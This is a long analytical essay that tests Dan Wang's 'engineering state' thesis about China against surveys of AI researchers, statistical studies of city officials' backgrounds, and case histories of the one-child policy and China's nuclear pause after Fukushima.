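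In *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of ‘Building’*, a review of *Breakneck* for the Made in China Journal, Wu (2025) objects to the contrast between engineers and lawyers. Every modern economy needs engineers to design projects and law to settle who owns the land and who compensates the injured, so a country doesn't have to choose between them. Wu explains China's speed mostly by incentives. Local governments gain from growth, can assemble land quickly and can borrow through state-backed lenders, and the political system limits lawsuits over compensation. A mayor who wasn't an engineer would have the same reasons to build. Wu also notes that some American states approve housing much faster than others, and that some Chinese localities avoid big projects. The training of national leaders can't explain these differences, because places within a country share the same national leaders.

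Wu's historical argument is less convincing. He suggests that countries promote technocrats while they industrialise and turn to law once they are richer, as the United States did after it had built its railways. If so, the share of engineers in China's leadership should fall as the country develops. But Wu acknowledges that it rose again after 2017, when China was already much richer. He attributes the rebound to a turn towards national security, which is plausible but means that a country's stage of development can't be the whole explanation.

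Grenville, an economist at the Lowy Institute in Sydney, calls the engineer–lawyer contrast "a neat heuristic device" but thinks American history contradicts it, since the same lawyerly country built the dams of the Tennessee Valley Authority and the interstate highways.

### Wang's reply

Wang conceded to ChinaTalk that "one can question whether Xi is really an engineer". In Statecraft's *Leninist Technocracy with Grand Opera Characteristics*, an interview about the book, he also agreed that some members of earlier Politburos never used their engineering degrees. But he says the aerospace and defence managers promoted in 2022 know how to run enormous projects and will listen to state companies and economic ministries, which always have another project ready. Palmer's complaint about empty degrees doesn't apply to these managers.

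The interviewer, Santi Ruiz, also raised the problem that the US Congress had far more lawyers in the late 1800s, when the country was building heavy industry and a vast rail network. Wang answered that the lawyers changed. Those of the railway age, and many New Dealers after them, had learned their trade by making deals, such as raising bonds for a new line. In the 1960s, after the damage from pesticides, urban motorways and the Vietnam War, students at Yale and Harvard decided to "sue the bastards", meaning the government, and the profession then learned to block deals.

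This is a good answer, probably the best anyone has given for his side, but it makes the degree nearly irrelevant. Two generations of Americans studied law and had opposite effects on building because they used their training differently. The 2022 Politburo differs from the previous one because of its new members' work experience. Wang's thesis is therefore strongest as a claim about careers, and a researcher testing it should sort officials by the work they were doing at 35 rather than by degree.

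At other points, Wang's argument seems to depend even less on officials' technical training. He calls his contrast between China and the United States "my device" for explaining the two countries without old terms such as "socialist" and "capitalist". He also expects China to remain an engineering state in 50 years, mainly because it has little liberal tradition and a party that gains legitimacy by building. If so, "engineering state" describes a style of government that could survive with hardly any engineers. The description may be accurate, but it would not help predict what a particular engineer would do about a risky AI system.

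### What surveys have found

The surveys that come closest to testing these ideas cover students, AI researchers and volunteers. None compares Chinese officials by field of study or reports separate figures for law graduates.

Zeng and Sun (2023) divide Chinese respondents by profession in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. They collected 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021, largely through the messaging app WeChat, and asked about "strong AI", meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans at everything. Overall, 77 percent thought that people should develop it, compared with 64 percent of scholars in the humanities and social sciences, the lowest of any group. Wang's thesis would predict this gap, but the group had only about 55 people, so chance alone could move its result by 13 points either way, about the size of the gap. The category also combines any legal scholars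 with historians and economists.

In the same survey, 68 percent of respondents believed that strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans, so many must have wanted to build it despite that belief. The 63 respondents with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies were slightly more likely than average both to want to build it and to see it as an existential risk. People who worked in AI were less likely than others to see an existential risk, but they and other natural scientists were also more likely to believe that strong AI would never arrive. The AI workers may therefore have been less worried because they doubted the technology, not because they were more tolerant of danger. The survey was also conducted more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

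Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, later asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and only 17 percent were worried. That is 51 points lower than Zeng and Sun's result, a difference nearly four times the gap between humanities scholars and the average respondent. The two surveys used different questions and samples, and either difference could easily outweigh an effect of training.

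Corvino and Li also found that 80 percent of the students expected AI to do more good than harm and that 85 percent wanted the government to regulate it. People can evidently support both a technology and controls on it, which does not fit well with theories that set builders against regulators. However, the students gave their WeChat IDs in order to be paid, so they may have been reluctant to disagree with the government, which itself favours regulation. Tsinghua's students, who lean more towards science, were less likely than Peking's to think that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans. Courses, temperament or school culture could explain the difference.

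Surveys of AI researchers help in a different way. Nearly everyone in them has technical training, so training can't explain much of the disagreement. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people in autumn 2019 who had published at two leading AI conferences. They asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems, on a scale from 0 to 3, and reported average answers by where people took their first degree:

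| Problem | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 2.10 | 2.50 | 2.81 |
| Failure of critical AI systems | 2.58 | 2.57 | 2.50 |
| Value alignment (AI that is safe and reflects human values) | 2.53 | 2.19 | 2.23 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.39 |
| US–China competition over AI | 2.26 | 1.90 | 1.59 |

Each figure for China comes from 17 to 31 people, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The gap between China and Europe on surveillance is too big to be explained that way. Very few of the people in the China samples can have been working in China. The three groups hardly differ on the failure of critical systems, the purest case of technology risk in the table.

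Sex made more difference than the country of a person's first degree. With other factors held constant, men rated the problems 0.28 points less important than everyone else did, while people with Chinese and American first degrees differed by only 0.03 points. Among Corvino and Li's students, men were also more optimistic about AI than women. Since engineering courses tend to have more men than law courses, comparing their students without accounting for sex could show a gap unrelated to what either group learned.

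Zhang and colleagues also compared the researchers with a sample of the American public. The researchers were slightly more concerned about critical systems failing (2.57 against 2.47) and less concerned about value alignment (2.35 against 2.55). The differences are small, but they roughly fit a group that takes familiar kinds of failure seriously and is less sure about unfamiliar ones. Some 68 percent of the researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, and 59 percent agreed that institutions should review research for possible harm before publishing it. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London found a similar mixture among 4,260 AI researchers in 2024. According to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), these researchers were more positive than the public about AI's benefits, yet thought it more important for society to debate the risks.

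Little of this evidence is specific to China. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a median 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI among researchers who graduated in Asia, compared with 5 percent for North America and Europe. But Asia includes India, Japan and South Korea, and the Asian graduates also gave higher odds of an extremely good outcome. By contrast, in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people who knew the Chinese research community described widespread doubt there that AI could rapidly improve itself, though this is second-hand. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk, only 17 of the 211 who gave a region were from Asia.

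What people have read about a risk may affect how they judge it more than their general training does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people who had all taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year. Those who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried. Reading the research may have made the others more worried, but people who already feared AI also had more reason to read it.

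## Statistical studies of officials' backgrounds and their policies

The surveys leave out Chinese officials, whose judgement matters most. But researchers can study officials without surveying them, because their career histories are public, as are figures on what their cities spend and emit. China has nearly 300 prefecture-level cities, the tier just below the provinces, and each has a party secretary and a mayor. Such a "city" includes the surrounding countryside and has about four million people on average. In *Incentives and Outcomes*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2013) found that between 2000 and 2009 mayors moved on after an average of 2.9 years and party secretaries after 3.4. This turnover lets researchers compare leaders with different backgrounds in the same city, such as an engineer and the law graduate who takes over.

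### How the rotation studies work

Comparing cities run by engineers with all other cities would be nearly worthless, because a steel town pollutes more than a beach resort whoever is mayor. Researchers therefore use panel data, which follow the same places over many years, and estimate an equation like this one:

*emissions = the city's usual level + the national effect of that year + β × (engineer in office) + everything else*

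The first term, a place fixed effect, accounts for whatever is permanent about a city, such as its coal or harbour. The second, a year fixed effect, accounts for whatever affects every city at once, such as a recession or a new national standard. "Engineer in office" is 1 when the mayor is an engineer and 0 otherwise, so β is the average change in emissions associated with having an engineer as mayor. The estimate of β comes only from cities that switch between engineers and other mayors.

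The method fails if something else in the city changes when the engineer arrives. This is quite likely in China because the party chooses where officials serve, and MacroPolo suspects that the party deliberately put technocrats in charge of provinces.

An invented example shows how this can produce a false result. Cities A and B both have mayors who studied law. The province decides to build a smelter in City A and sends an engineer to run the city, while City B gets another law graduate. Emissions, in thousands of tons a year, then change like this:

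| Invented figures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A (gets an engineer and a smelter) | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| City B (gets another law graduate) | 40 | 45 | +5 |

The "after" column alone would suggest that engineers add 75 thousand tons. The place fixed effect removes most of that, because A was always dirtier, and the year fixed effect removes the 5 thousand tons that a good year for industry added in both cities. A regression with both fixed effects would attribute the remaining 15 thousand tons to the engineer. But the smelter produced all of it and would have opened under any mayor, so the engineer's true effect is zero.

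If provinces routinely sent engineers to cities that were about to industrialise, researchers could wrongly attribute the resulting pollution to the engineers. Adding more cities would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. If provinces instead sent engineers to cities that were about to close their old plants, the error would run the other way, and engineers would appear to reduce pollution.

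### Party secretaries who rose inside their province

*The Limits of Career Concerns in Federalism* (Persson and Zhuravskaya, 2015) deals with this problem better than most studies. It covers 30 provinces from 1980 to 2005, when 160 people held 180 posts as provincial party secretary. About a third of the posts went to "locals", who had risen from low to high office in the province they governed. The rest went to outsiders, who had risen elsewhere.

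The central leadership might send outsiders to the provinces where local ties worry it. Persson and Zhuravskaya therefore looked for an instrument, something that affects who becomes provincial secretary but has no other effect on policy. A new general secretary of the party likes to appoint allies, and he is more likely to have them in provinces where he once worked. He also prefers to wait until the sitting secretaries finish their five-year terms, which began under his predecessor. So after Jiang Zemin took over in 1989, Hubei and Jilin, where he had worked, became more likely to get a local secretary once the previous secretary's term ended.

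Provincial officials who were locals spent a larger share of the budget on education and health care and a smaller share on infrastructure. Their provinces had more primary school teachers per person and less construction. They also raised less money from informal charges on businesses, which may be a sign of less corruption. The party rewarded infrastructure, and locals were less likely than outsiders to be promoted, so these choices seem to have hurt their careers.

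The gap did not close as outsiders learned about the province, which it should have done if they had merely lacked local knowledge. Secretaries who were born or had studied in the province did not behave like those who had worked their way up in it. Persson and Zhuravskaya conclude that secretaries who had risen within the province were probably looking after the lower-level officials who had helped them.

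This is good evidence that an official's past can affect policy, though it concerns where officials worked rather than what they studied. The instrument is also imperfect, because a general secretary might also steer money to his old provinces, which would change their spending whoever ran them. Tying the instrument to the end of terms reduces this concern.

The result also doesn't seem to hold for mayors. Teng and Tian (2025), in *Political incentives and local connections*, used panel data on prefecture-level cities from 2003 to 2013 and found no stable effect of a mayor's local connections on public spending. Mayors with strong political incentives did invest more in public goods that serve the economy. Teng and Tian attribute the lack of a stable effect to the rules that keep officials out of their home areas and move them around, which they think turn mayors into "roving bandits" with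 little stake in the place they govern. Both studies could be right, because a provincial secretary who spent decades being promoted within one province has had much longer than a mayor to form loyalties.

### Engineering degrees and sulphur dioxide

Shen's MIT master's thesis, *Do local government-industry linkages affect air quality?* (2017), directly tests for an effect of mayors' field of degree. It covers 276 cities from 2003 to 2010 and uses both kinds of fixed effect. Mayors had engineering degrees in 21 percent of city-years, science degrees in 7 percent and "humanities" degrees in 61 percent. The "humanities" category almost certainly includes economics and probably law, so the thesis has no separate result for law graduates.

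The main outcome is sulphur dioxide, which comes largely from burning coal. The average city emitted about 64 thousand tons a year.

| Mayor's background | Estimated effect (thousand tons a year) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Career in industry | +4.1 | 0.4 to 7.7 |
| Engineering degree | +2.2 | −1.0 to 5.3 |
| Science degree | −0.7 | −6.7 to 5.2 |
| Humanities degree | +0.6 | −2.3 to 3.4 |

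Only the effect of an industrial career is statistically significant, at about 6 percent of the average city's emissions. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that careers matter more than degrees, though they seem to support that view. The range for engineering degrees includes 4.1, so an engineering degree could easily have the same effect as an industrial career. Shen also tested each characteristic separately, so a mayor who studied engineering and then spent 20 years at a steel company counts in both rows, and the table doesn't show the effect of his degree separately from that of his job.

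The finding about industry is itself rather shaky. Shen tested 17 characteristics against emissions and three came out significant, but on average about one in 20 such tests will do so by luck. More worryingly, the share of mayors who have worked in industry is 17 percent in the set of biographies behind the table and 42 percent in the thesis's other set. The two sets don't cover exactly the same mayors, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

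The results for other measures of pollution are less clear. With fixed effects, having an engineer as mayor made practically no difference to the share of sulphur dioxide that plants removed from their exhaust. A summary table in the thesis marks this effect as significant, but the regression behind it gives an effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a cruder comparison of the years around each handover, the share fell by about two percentage points when engineers arrived and rose by three when they left, although the statistical evidence is weak.

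Cities whose mayors came from industry had dirtier air and more wastewater, but the share of their wastewater that met the official standard was two percentage points higher. These mayors may have cared more about production than about pollution in general, or they may have known how to treat water.

Shen assumes that the rotation of mayors is unrelated to pollution, and supports this by showing that mayors who made their cities' industry cleaner were no more likely to be promoted. That test looks at where mayors go next, so it doesn't address the smelter example, which concerns where they come from and why the province sent them. Shen acknowledges that these assignments are not random.

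The effect of officials' degrees would probably be small even if it were measured perfectly. Lu Shengfeng and Wang Chongyang (2016), in *官员特征、经济禀赋与经济发展*, matched the careers of city party secretaries from 2000 to 2010 with satellite images of night-time lights, a proxy for economic development. A city's initial economic endowment explained 29 percent of its level of development, while all the secretary's personal characteristics together explained about 13 percent. They warn that the second figure may be too high if superiors match officials to cities. In a more recent study, *“学而优则仕”还是“仕而优则学”？*, Ma Xueguang and Jiang Ce (2026) built a database of city leaders from 2013 to 2021, but they sort leaders by how continuous their education was, not by subject, and the outcome they study is also economic development.

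The most relevant finding on caution is that directors of provincial environmental protection departments tended to regulate more strictly if they had studied environmental protection or worked in the field. Han, Liu and Wang studied these directors in 2016, and Li, Zhang and Han (2022) summarise the results in *Regional differences of COVID-19 pandemic prevention in China*. Training in a particular danger may therefore make officials more careful about that danger, which is different from saying that engineers like to build. The result may also reflect selection, since people who choose to study environmental protection probably care about it already.

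### Covid-19 in 287 prefectures

Li and colleagues wanted to know why some places had fewer Covid-19 cases than others in the first wave. They compared 287 prefecture-level areas outside Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, by the number of confirmed cases per 100,000 people up to March 18, 2020. The average was 0.96. They then looked at the backgrounds of each area's party secretary and mayor, treated as a team:

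| Team's background | Difference in cases per 100,000 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Experience in a company | −0.28 | 0.044 |
| The two leaders trained in different fields | −0.26 | 0.071 |
| Experience in the health sector | −0.43 | 0.094 |
| Judicial or military experience | −0.09 | 0.549 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the background made no difference. Only company experience is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The result for judicial experience, the closest test here of officials with legal backgrounds, is inconclusive.

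Only the second row covers subjects of study. It suggests that two leaders who had studied different subjects, such as an arts graduate and a science graduate, may have done better than two with similar training. But Li and colleagues recorded only whether the two leaders differed. A city run by two engineers is in the same group as a city run by two law graduates, so the result can't show which kind of training was better in an epidemic.

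The study is also cross-sectional, without place fixed effects. Cities with more doctors had more cases, presumably because rich, well-connected cities have more of both. Teams with central government experience also had more cases, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because many of them worked near Hubei. These explanations are sensible, but Li and colleagues treat the favourable results, such as the one for company experience, as signs of skill, when hidden differences between cities could explain those just as well. They also left out 26 areas that reported no cases, which had done best by their own measure.

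### Promotion as a rival explanation

Officials might build infrastructure simply because it helps their careers. Wu and colleagues tested this using data on 976 party secretaries and 1,075 mayors in 283 cities between 2000 and 2009. They argue that spending on roads and public transport raises economic growth, which wins officials promotion. The spending also raises land prices, which helps pay for more roads because cities earn money by selling land leases.

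Their estimates compare cities or officials that are one standard deviation apart, a common measure of a typical difference. One standard deviation more transport spending went with 0.16 percentage points more growth and 4.5 points faster growth in land prices the following year. Beating the previous leader's growth record by one standard deviation raised a mayor's chance of promotion by 10 points and a party secretary's by 4.8. One standard deviation more spending on sewage, waste and parks went with a chance of promotion 6.3 points lower for mayors and 8.5 points lower for party secretaries, even though it also went with cleaner air in the cities with air quality records.

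City leaders seem to have understood this. Wu and colleagues used web searches to estimate how much each provincial party secretary emphasised infrastructure or the environment. Cities under secretaries who emphasised infrastructure later spent somewhat more on transport, but cities under secretaries who emphasised the environment spent no more on it, and possibly less.

None of this requires the mayor to be an engineer, and in Shen's data, which cover nearly the same years, about four in five mayors were not engineers. Transport's share of urban infrastructure investment also rose from 60 percent in 2000 to 73 percent in 2010, while the share of technocrats on the Central Committee was falling.

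But the rival explanation doesn't rule out Wang's. Wu and colleagues suggest that the party may favour dams, highways and other megaprojects because of a long-standing "technocratic" idea of development. If engineers at the top decided to promote officials for growth, a law graduate who built bridges to please them would be evidence for the engineering state. Studies of how mayors respond to incentives can't show why national leaders chose those incentives.

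The link between building and promotion is also weaker than it first appears. Wu and colleagues report only correlations, and growth predicted promotion while transport spending by itself did not. If we assume that a standard deviation of growth is about three percentage points, the extra 0.16 points of growth from transport would raise a mayor's chance of promotion by only about half a percentage point. Research published in 2026 also found that approval for a high-speed rail line did not significantly improve the promotion chances of a city's mayor or party secretary.

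Officials may build because they expect a reward. Sun (2022), in *The Innovation Cost of Short Political Horizons*, compared city leaders who had worked with influential superiors with leaders who lacked such connections. The connected leaders could expect earlier promotion, and they pursued fast growth by spending more on infrastructure, which hurt innovation. *Political cycles of infrastructure investment*, a study of 2,399 leaders in 283 cities between 2002 and 2016, found that infrastructure investment growth rises and then falls over a leader's time in office, and attributed this to political incentives. A leader's first degree can't explain the pattern, because it doesn't change during his time in office.

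Mayors may also have reasons other than ambition to invest in public projects. In *Public Investment As Downward Benefit Distribution*, Li, Li and Zhang (2023) matched contracts for public–private projects with the mayors who served from 2010 to 2017. They argue that mayors use such projects to hand out benefits and secure local support.

*Do networks or performance impact the promotion of Chinese officials?* describes scholars' disagreement over whether the party promotes city leaders for good results. Zuo (2015) found that neither performance nor connections affected mayors' promotions, while Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) found that performance helped county officials win promotion but not prefectural or provincial officials. *Meritocracy or patronage* argues that leaders need loyal followers to survive political struggles, so they often put patronage ahead of competence when recruiting. Incentives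 explain local building better than officials' degrees do, mostly because incentives can account for changes during one person's term. But the popular view that the party promotes whoever delivers growth is probably too simple.

### From mayors to AI policy

City leaders carry out policies that others have made, and they don't write China's national AI rules. None of these datasets include the CAC, the agency that leads on AI regulation. Most of the data also predate 2014, so they hardly cover the aerospace engineers Xi promoted later. In the years that Wu and colleagues studied, officials with experience in a state-owned company were less likely to be promoted, especially if they were party secretaries.

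The promotion explanation doesn't apply easily to top leaders either. A member of the Politburo Standing Committee has almost no higher post to seek, although he can still lose the one he has. If national leaders still favour big projects, their reasons must differ from a mayor's, and their training might matter more.

Spending is also a poor measure of caution. Being careful with a dangerous technology often means refusing permission or delaying a launch, which costs the government little and may never appear in a budget. Two mayors could also spend the same amount on a bridge, one on a longer span and the other on stronger supports. Sulphur dioxide is only a slightly better test, because it is a familiar pollutant for which Beijing had already set targets. A mayor's record on it mainly reflects how hard he enforced those targets, not how he would judge a new danger that nobody had measured.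 The early weeks of Covid-19 came closer to testing that judgement, but confirmed cases also depend on testing and luck. Accident records and safety inspections would be more relevant, provided that researchers could correct for dishonest reporting, which would make a mayor who hid accidents look more careful than one who reported them.

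## Three earlier cases: the one-child policy, nuclear power after Fukushima, and gene editing

China's leaders make a major decision about a dangerous technology only a few times in a decade, too rarely to study with the methods used for mayors. Historians can instead reconstruct such decisions one at a time and ask who gave advice, what they had studied, who objected and who had the final say. Scientists or engineers were prominent in all three cases below: the limit of one child per couple in 1980, the pause in approving nuclear reactors in 2011, and the response to the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. The first is the best-known case of a Chinese scientist shaping national policy, and Wang relies on it heavily, although birth planning is not a technology in the usual sense.

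### Song Jian's projections

According to *The Experiment of Eight Million People*, an Oxford thesis (Riley 2017), the party's slogan on births in 1978 was "one is best, two at most". By September 1980 the party was asking couples to stop at one. Historians disagree about how much of this change was due to Song Jian, a missile scientist.

Song had no training in demography. He took advanced degrees in Moscow in military science and cybernetics, the mathematics of controlling systems, according to a Chinese-language report carried by Wenxuecity (2024). During the Cultural Revolution, military officials sent him to a launch site in the Gobi Desert to keep him out of the turmoil. The space scientist Qian Xuesen helped him rise as his patron, according to UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010).

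In 1975 Song visited the University of Twente in the Netherlands and met the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder, whom he saw again in Finland three years later. Olsder told him how he and others had applied mathematical models to birth rates, inspired by warnings that the world would run short of resources. The most famous of these warnings was *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists and businesspeople.

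Song's model, in simplified form, has two equations:

*∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂a = −μp*

*births per year = β × ∫ k·h·p da*

Here *p* is the number of people of age *a* at time *t*. In the first equation, everybody gets a year older each year and a fraction *μ* of each age group dies. In the second, the number of births depends on how many people there are at each age, what share of them are women (*k*), at what ages women have children (*h*), and how many children the average woman has (*β*). Song treated *β* as something the state could adjust to steer the population to a chosen size, as an engineer adjusts thrust to steer a missile to its target.

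He and his colleagues then ran the model a century ahead with different values of *β*. These are their main results, rounded:

| Children per woman | Projected population |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.26 billion in 2080 and still growing |
| 2.3 | 2.1 billion in 2080 and still growing |
| 2.0 | Peak of about 1.5 billion around 2050 |
| 1.5 | Peak of about 1.2 billion in the 2020s, then just under 0.8 billion in 2080 |
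| 1.0 | Peak of about 1.05 billion soon after 2000, then under 0.4 billion in 2080 |

Simple arithmetic gives a rough check on the largest figure. A woman with three children has on average about 1.46 daughters, of whom perhaps 1.4 live long enough to become mothers, so each generation is about 1.4 times the size of the one before. A century holds about three and a half generations, and 1.4 to the power of 3.5 is about 3.2, so China's population of just under a billion in 1980 would have grown to a little over three billion by 2080. Song's total is about a billion higher, largely because China's population was so young in 1980. The huge generation born in the 1960s had yet to have its children.

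The arithmetic was therefore correct, but the assumption behind the top row was unrealistic. Chinese women had an average of 5.81 children in 1970 and 2.72 in 1978, according to a paper for the United Nations by Gu and Cai (2011). For the population to reach 4.26 billion, fertility would have had to rise back to three children per woman and stay there for a hundred years. White (2016), in *China's Population Policy In Historical Context*, also describes the data behind the scientists' calculations as faulty and inadequate.

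To choose a row of the table, Song needed a target population. His group claimed that the best population for China in about 2080 was 700 million or less. Two children per woman would leave China with roughly twice that number, and even 1.5 would slightly exceed it. Anyone who accepted the target had more or less accepted the one-child policy, whatever the computer produced. But the target was based on contestable guesses about food, water and living standards, and the equations could not make those guesses more reliable.

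The model also had no term for the difficulty or harm of changing *β*. It left out forced abortions, rural families' preference for sons, and the old people who would have only one child to support them.

### The objectors at Chengdu

Riley describes three proposals that population specialists considered at a meeting in Chengdu in December 1979. Liu Zheng, a demographer, wanted the state to ban third births and strongly encourage couples to have only one child. Song wanted to limit nearly all couples to one child. Liang Zhongtang, from the Communist Party school of Shanxi province, wanted to let couples have two children if they married late and left a long gap between births.

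Liang was a self-taught demographer who had never been to college, according to Marketplace (2010). He worked out his projections by hand, while Song had some of the first computer models in China. Liang warned of what he called the "4-2-1" problem, in which one adult child has to help support two parents and four grandparents. His forecast was good, but people at the conference seem to have ignored it. Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades* reports that nobody there spoke for or against his idea.

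Chengdu was only partly a contest between engineers and social scientists. Liu, a social scientist, also wanted most couples to stop at one child, and Song's best-known ally was an economist, Tian Xueyuan, who joined him in warning about the 4.26 billion. Tian recalls attending meetings on population that the party's Secretariat commissioned in 1980, and drafting the report to the Secretariat. The report argued for one child per couple, but also set out problems that the policy might cause and what to do about them. So if the leaders underestimated the dangers, it was not because their advisers were all missile scientists who had overlooked them.

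### Did the model carry the decision?

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh is the main source for the view that it did. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that Song used the resources of defence science and the confidence of an elite scientist to redefine China's population problem, then offered a radical solution and persuaded the leadership that there was no other. In an earlier article, *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), she traced the policy's core ideas to Western science rather than to communist ideology.

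Several later writers accept her account. Guo, Yi and Zhang (2026), in *From Birth Control to Pronatalism*, call the missile scientists' intervention a pivotal catalyst. Defence scientists had enormous prestige at the time, and in their account Song's numbers overwhelmed the social scientists' more cautious, qualitative arguments. White likewise thinks the scientists convinced Deng Xiaoping.

The first argument against this account is about timing. In *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015), Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai show that the leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978. Riley adds that Chen Muhua, the vice premier in charge of birth planning, and Li Xiannian, a party vice chairman, were promoting it in speeches in spring 1979. Song began sending his reports to officials only at the end of 1979. By then doctors had also increased the number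 of birth control operations, from 21.7 million in 1978 to 30.6 million in 1979, and abortions had risen from 5.4 million to 7.9 million.

Whyte and his co-authors calculate that at least 70 percent of the decline in fertility between 1970 and the 2010s happened before the one-child policy began. During the 1970s the state pressed people to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. Birth planning workers tracked women's menstrual cycles, and officials threatened to deny household registration to babies born outside the quota. Guo and colleagues cite estimates that attribute between 30 and 50 percent of that decade's decline to the campaign. Mao had complained as early as 1957 that China had plans for making cloth, tables and steel but none for making people. Chinese officials could therefore treat births as production targets, and coerce people to meet them, without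 help from Song, a missile scientist.

Greenhalgh and her critics are closer than Wikipedia's *One-child policy* suggests. It presents all this as a refutation of Greenhalgh, and quotes Wang Feng and others as writing that "the idea of the one-child policy came from leaders within the Party". Liang, who was at Chengdu, also rejects her account. But Whyte and his co-authors cite Greenhalgh's book as a source, agree that Song's group gave the leaders a scientific-sounding justification, and concede that the record of how the leaders decided is still unclear. Greenhalgh writes that the new "scientific" approach broke a political logjam, which implies that some leaders already wanted to go in this direction.

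Song probably had more effect on how strict the limit was and how soon it came than on whether the party tightened its rules at all. Yi Fuxian, a long-standing campaigner against the policy, gives a similar sequence in the Taipei Times (2026): Chen proposed the limit in 1979 with the support of Deng and the veteran leader Chen Yun, and the leadership decided to go ahead the following year, after Song and Tian's warning. Olsder, too, thinks China would have adopted some kind of population policy even if he had never met Song, though perhaps later.

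Whatever Song's share in the decision, the people who made it were not engineers. Chen Yun had started out as an apprentice at a publishing house and Li Xiannian as a carpenter, and Deng had no technical degree. The one-child policy is therefore better evidence that engineers can influence leaders who lack their training than that leaders with engineering degrees govern badly. Leaders without that training may even be easier to impress with a computer printout, since an engineer might have asked where the 3.0 figure came from.

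### Thirty-five years of one child

The party announced the policy in an open letter to its members in September 1980. The letter was formally a request, but officials soon made compliance compulsory. According to Yi, the leaders chose a letter over legislation because senior figures were sceptical. The national legislature didn't pass a law on family planning until 2001, by which time officials had been enforcing birth limits for three decades.

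The 2001 law, however, kept the policy's limits and gave them a legal basis they had lacked, so legislation did not protect people from the policy.

In 1984 Liang wrote to the birth planning authorities, and his report reached Premier Zhao Ziyang and the party's general secretary, Hu Yaobang, who let him test his alternative. From 1985 the county of Yicheng in Shanxi allowed couples two children if they married late and spaced the births. Three other rural areas ran similar schemes, and together they covered about eight million people. Riley judges that the schemes were popular and had good results. They provided some evidence that a gentler policy could work, but the national one-child limit lasted until the end of 2015.

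By then Song had official power of his own. He became a state councillor, a rank just below vice premier, and later president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Yi says that after 1989 Song persuaded Jiang Zemin, the new party leader and an electrical engineer, to tighten the policy. Riley reports that Song was still intervening to protect it in 2007. These episodes fit Wang's thesis better than the original decision does, but there were other reasons for the policy to survive. The birth planning commission had more than 500,000 employees in 2005, and from 1991 local officials could lose promotions if they missed their birth targets.

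Demographers also made bad projections. According to Yi, when the government was considering a general two-child policy in 2012, 17 official demographers predicted that it would push fertility above 4.4 children per woman. The government relaxed the rules only partly, and the extra births fell far short of official forecasts. Yi had made competing forecasts and is not a neutral source. Still, the demographers made much the same mistake as Song, assuming that fertility would be well above its level at the time if people could choose how many children to have.

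### Nuclear power after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. China then had 13 reactors operating and more than 25 under construction, the largest building programme in the world.

Five days after the Fukushima accident began, the State Council ordered safety inspections of all China's nuclear facilities. It also stopped approving new plants, including projects where preliminary work had already begun, until the country had a nuclear safety plan. Builders had started work on ten reactors in 2010 but started none in 2011. Premier Wen Jiabao, who chaired the State Council meeting, was a geologist, and about half the members of Hu Jintao's Politburo were technocrats.

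China's government suspended approvals for new nuclear plants within a week of the Fukushima accident, at some cost to state companies that had already prepared sites and ordered equipment. Engineers were unusually well represented among the country's leaders, so the decision is evidence against the view that engineers in government can only build.

The inspections took about nine months. Teams from the nuclear safety regulator, the energy administration and the earthquake administration checked reactors in operation and under construction, as well as research reactors and fuel plants. They concluded that the power plants broadly met Chinese rules and international standards, but found weaknesses of the kind that had mattered in Japan. The flood defences at Qinshan, China's oldest nuclear power plant, fell short of updated requirements, and some plants had no guidelines for managing a severe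 accident. The regulator told operators to fix these problems and install backups such as mobile generators and pumps.

In October 2012 the State Council allowed construction to resume on three main conditions. It would approve only a few coastal projects before the end of 2015, no inland plant could go ahead in that period, and new reactors had to meet "third-generation" safety standards. Third-generation reactors are generally less likely to melt down and better at containing the damage if they do.

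This was a real restriction, but the government carried on building nuclear plants after a pause in which it tested its reactors and raised its standards. The new plan called for 58 gigawatts of capacity in operation by 2020. Before the accident, officials had talked about 70 or more, but the last formal plan, from 2007, had aimed for only 40.

### The regulator and the physicist

Li Ganjie ran China's nuclear safety regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, throughout this period. He had studied reactor engineering at Tsinghua University and spent two years studying in France. Yu records that he joined the regulator as a senior engineer in 1993 and became its director in 2006, after a posting at the Chinese embassy in Paris. He was a technocrat, but his technical work was checking reactors rather than building or selling them.

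In April 2009, almost two years before Fukushima, Li warned at an international conference in Beijing that expanding too fast would threaten construction quality and the safe operation of plants. In January 2011 the State Council's own research office also advised slower growth and a stronger, more independent regulator. The programme continued despite these warnings until the accident stopped it, and policymakers could then use the advice they already had.

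Li's influence had clear limits. His agency belonged to the Ministry of Environmental Protection, where he was a deputy minister. It could license and inspect reactors, but it did not decide how many China would build. The State Council set those targets, and the energy planners and big nuclear companies had more influence over them than Li's agency did. Li never opposed nuclear power itself, which also helped him. He later joined the Politburo, so his caution evidently did not harm his career.

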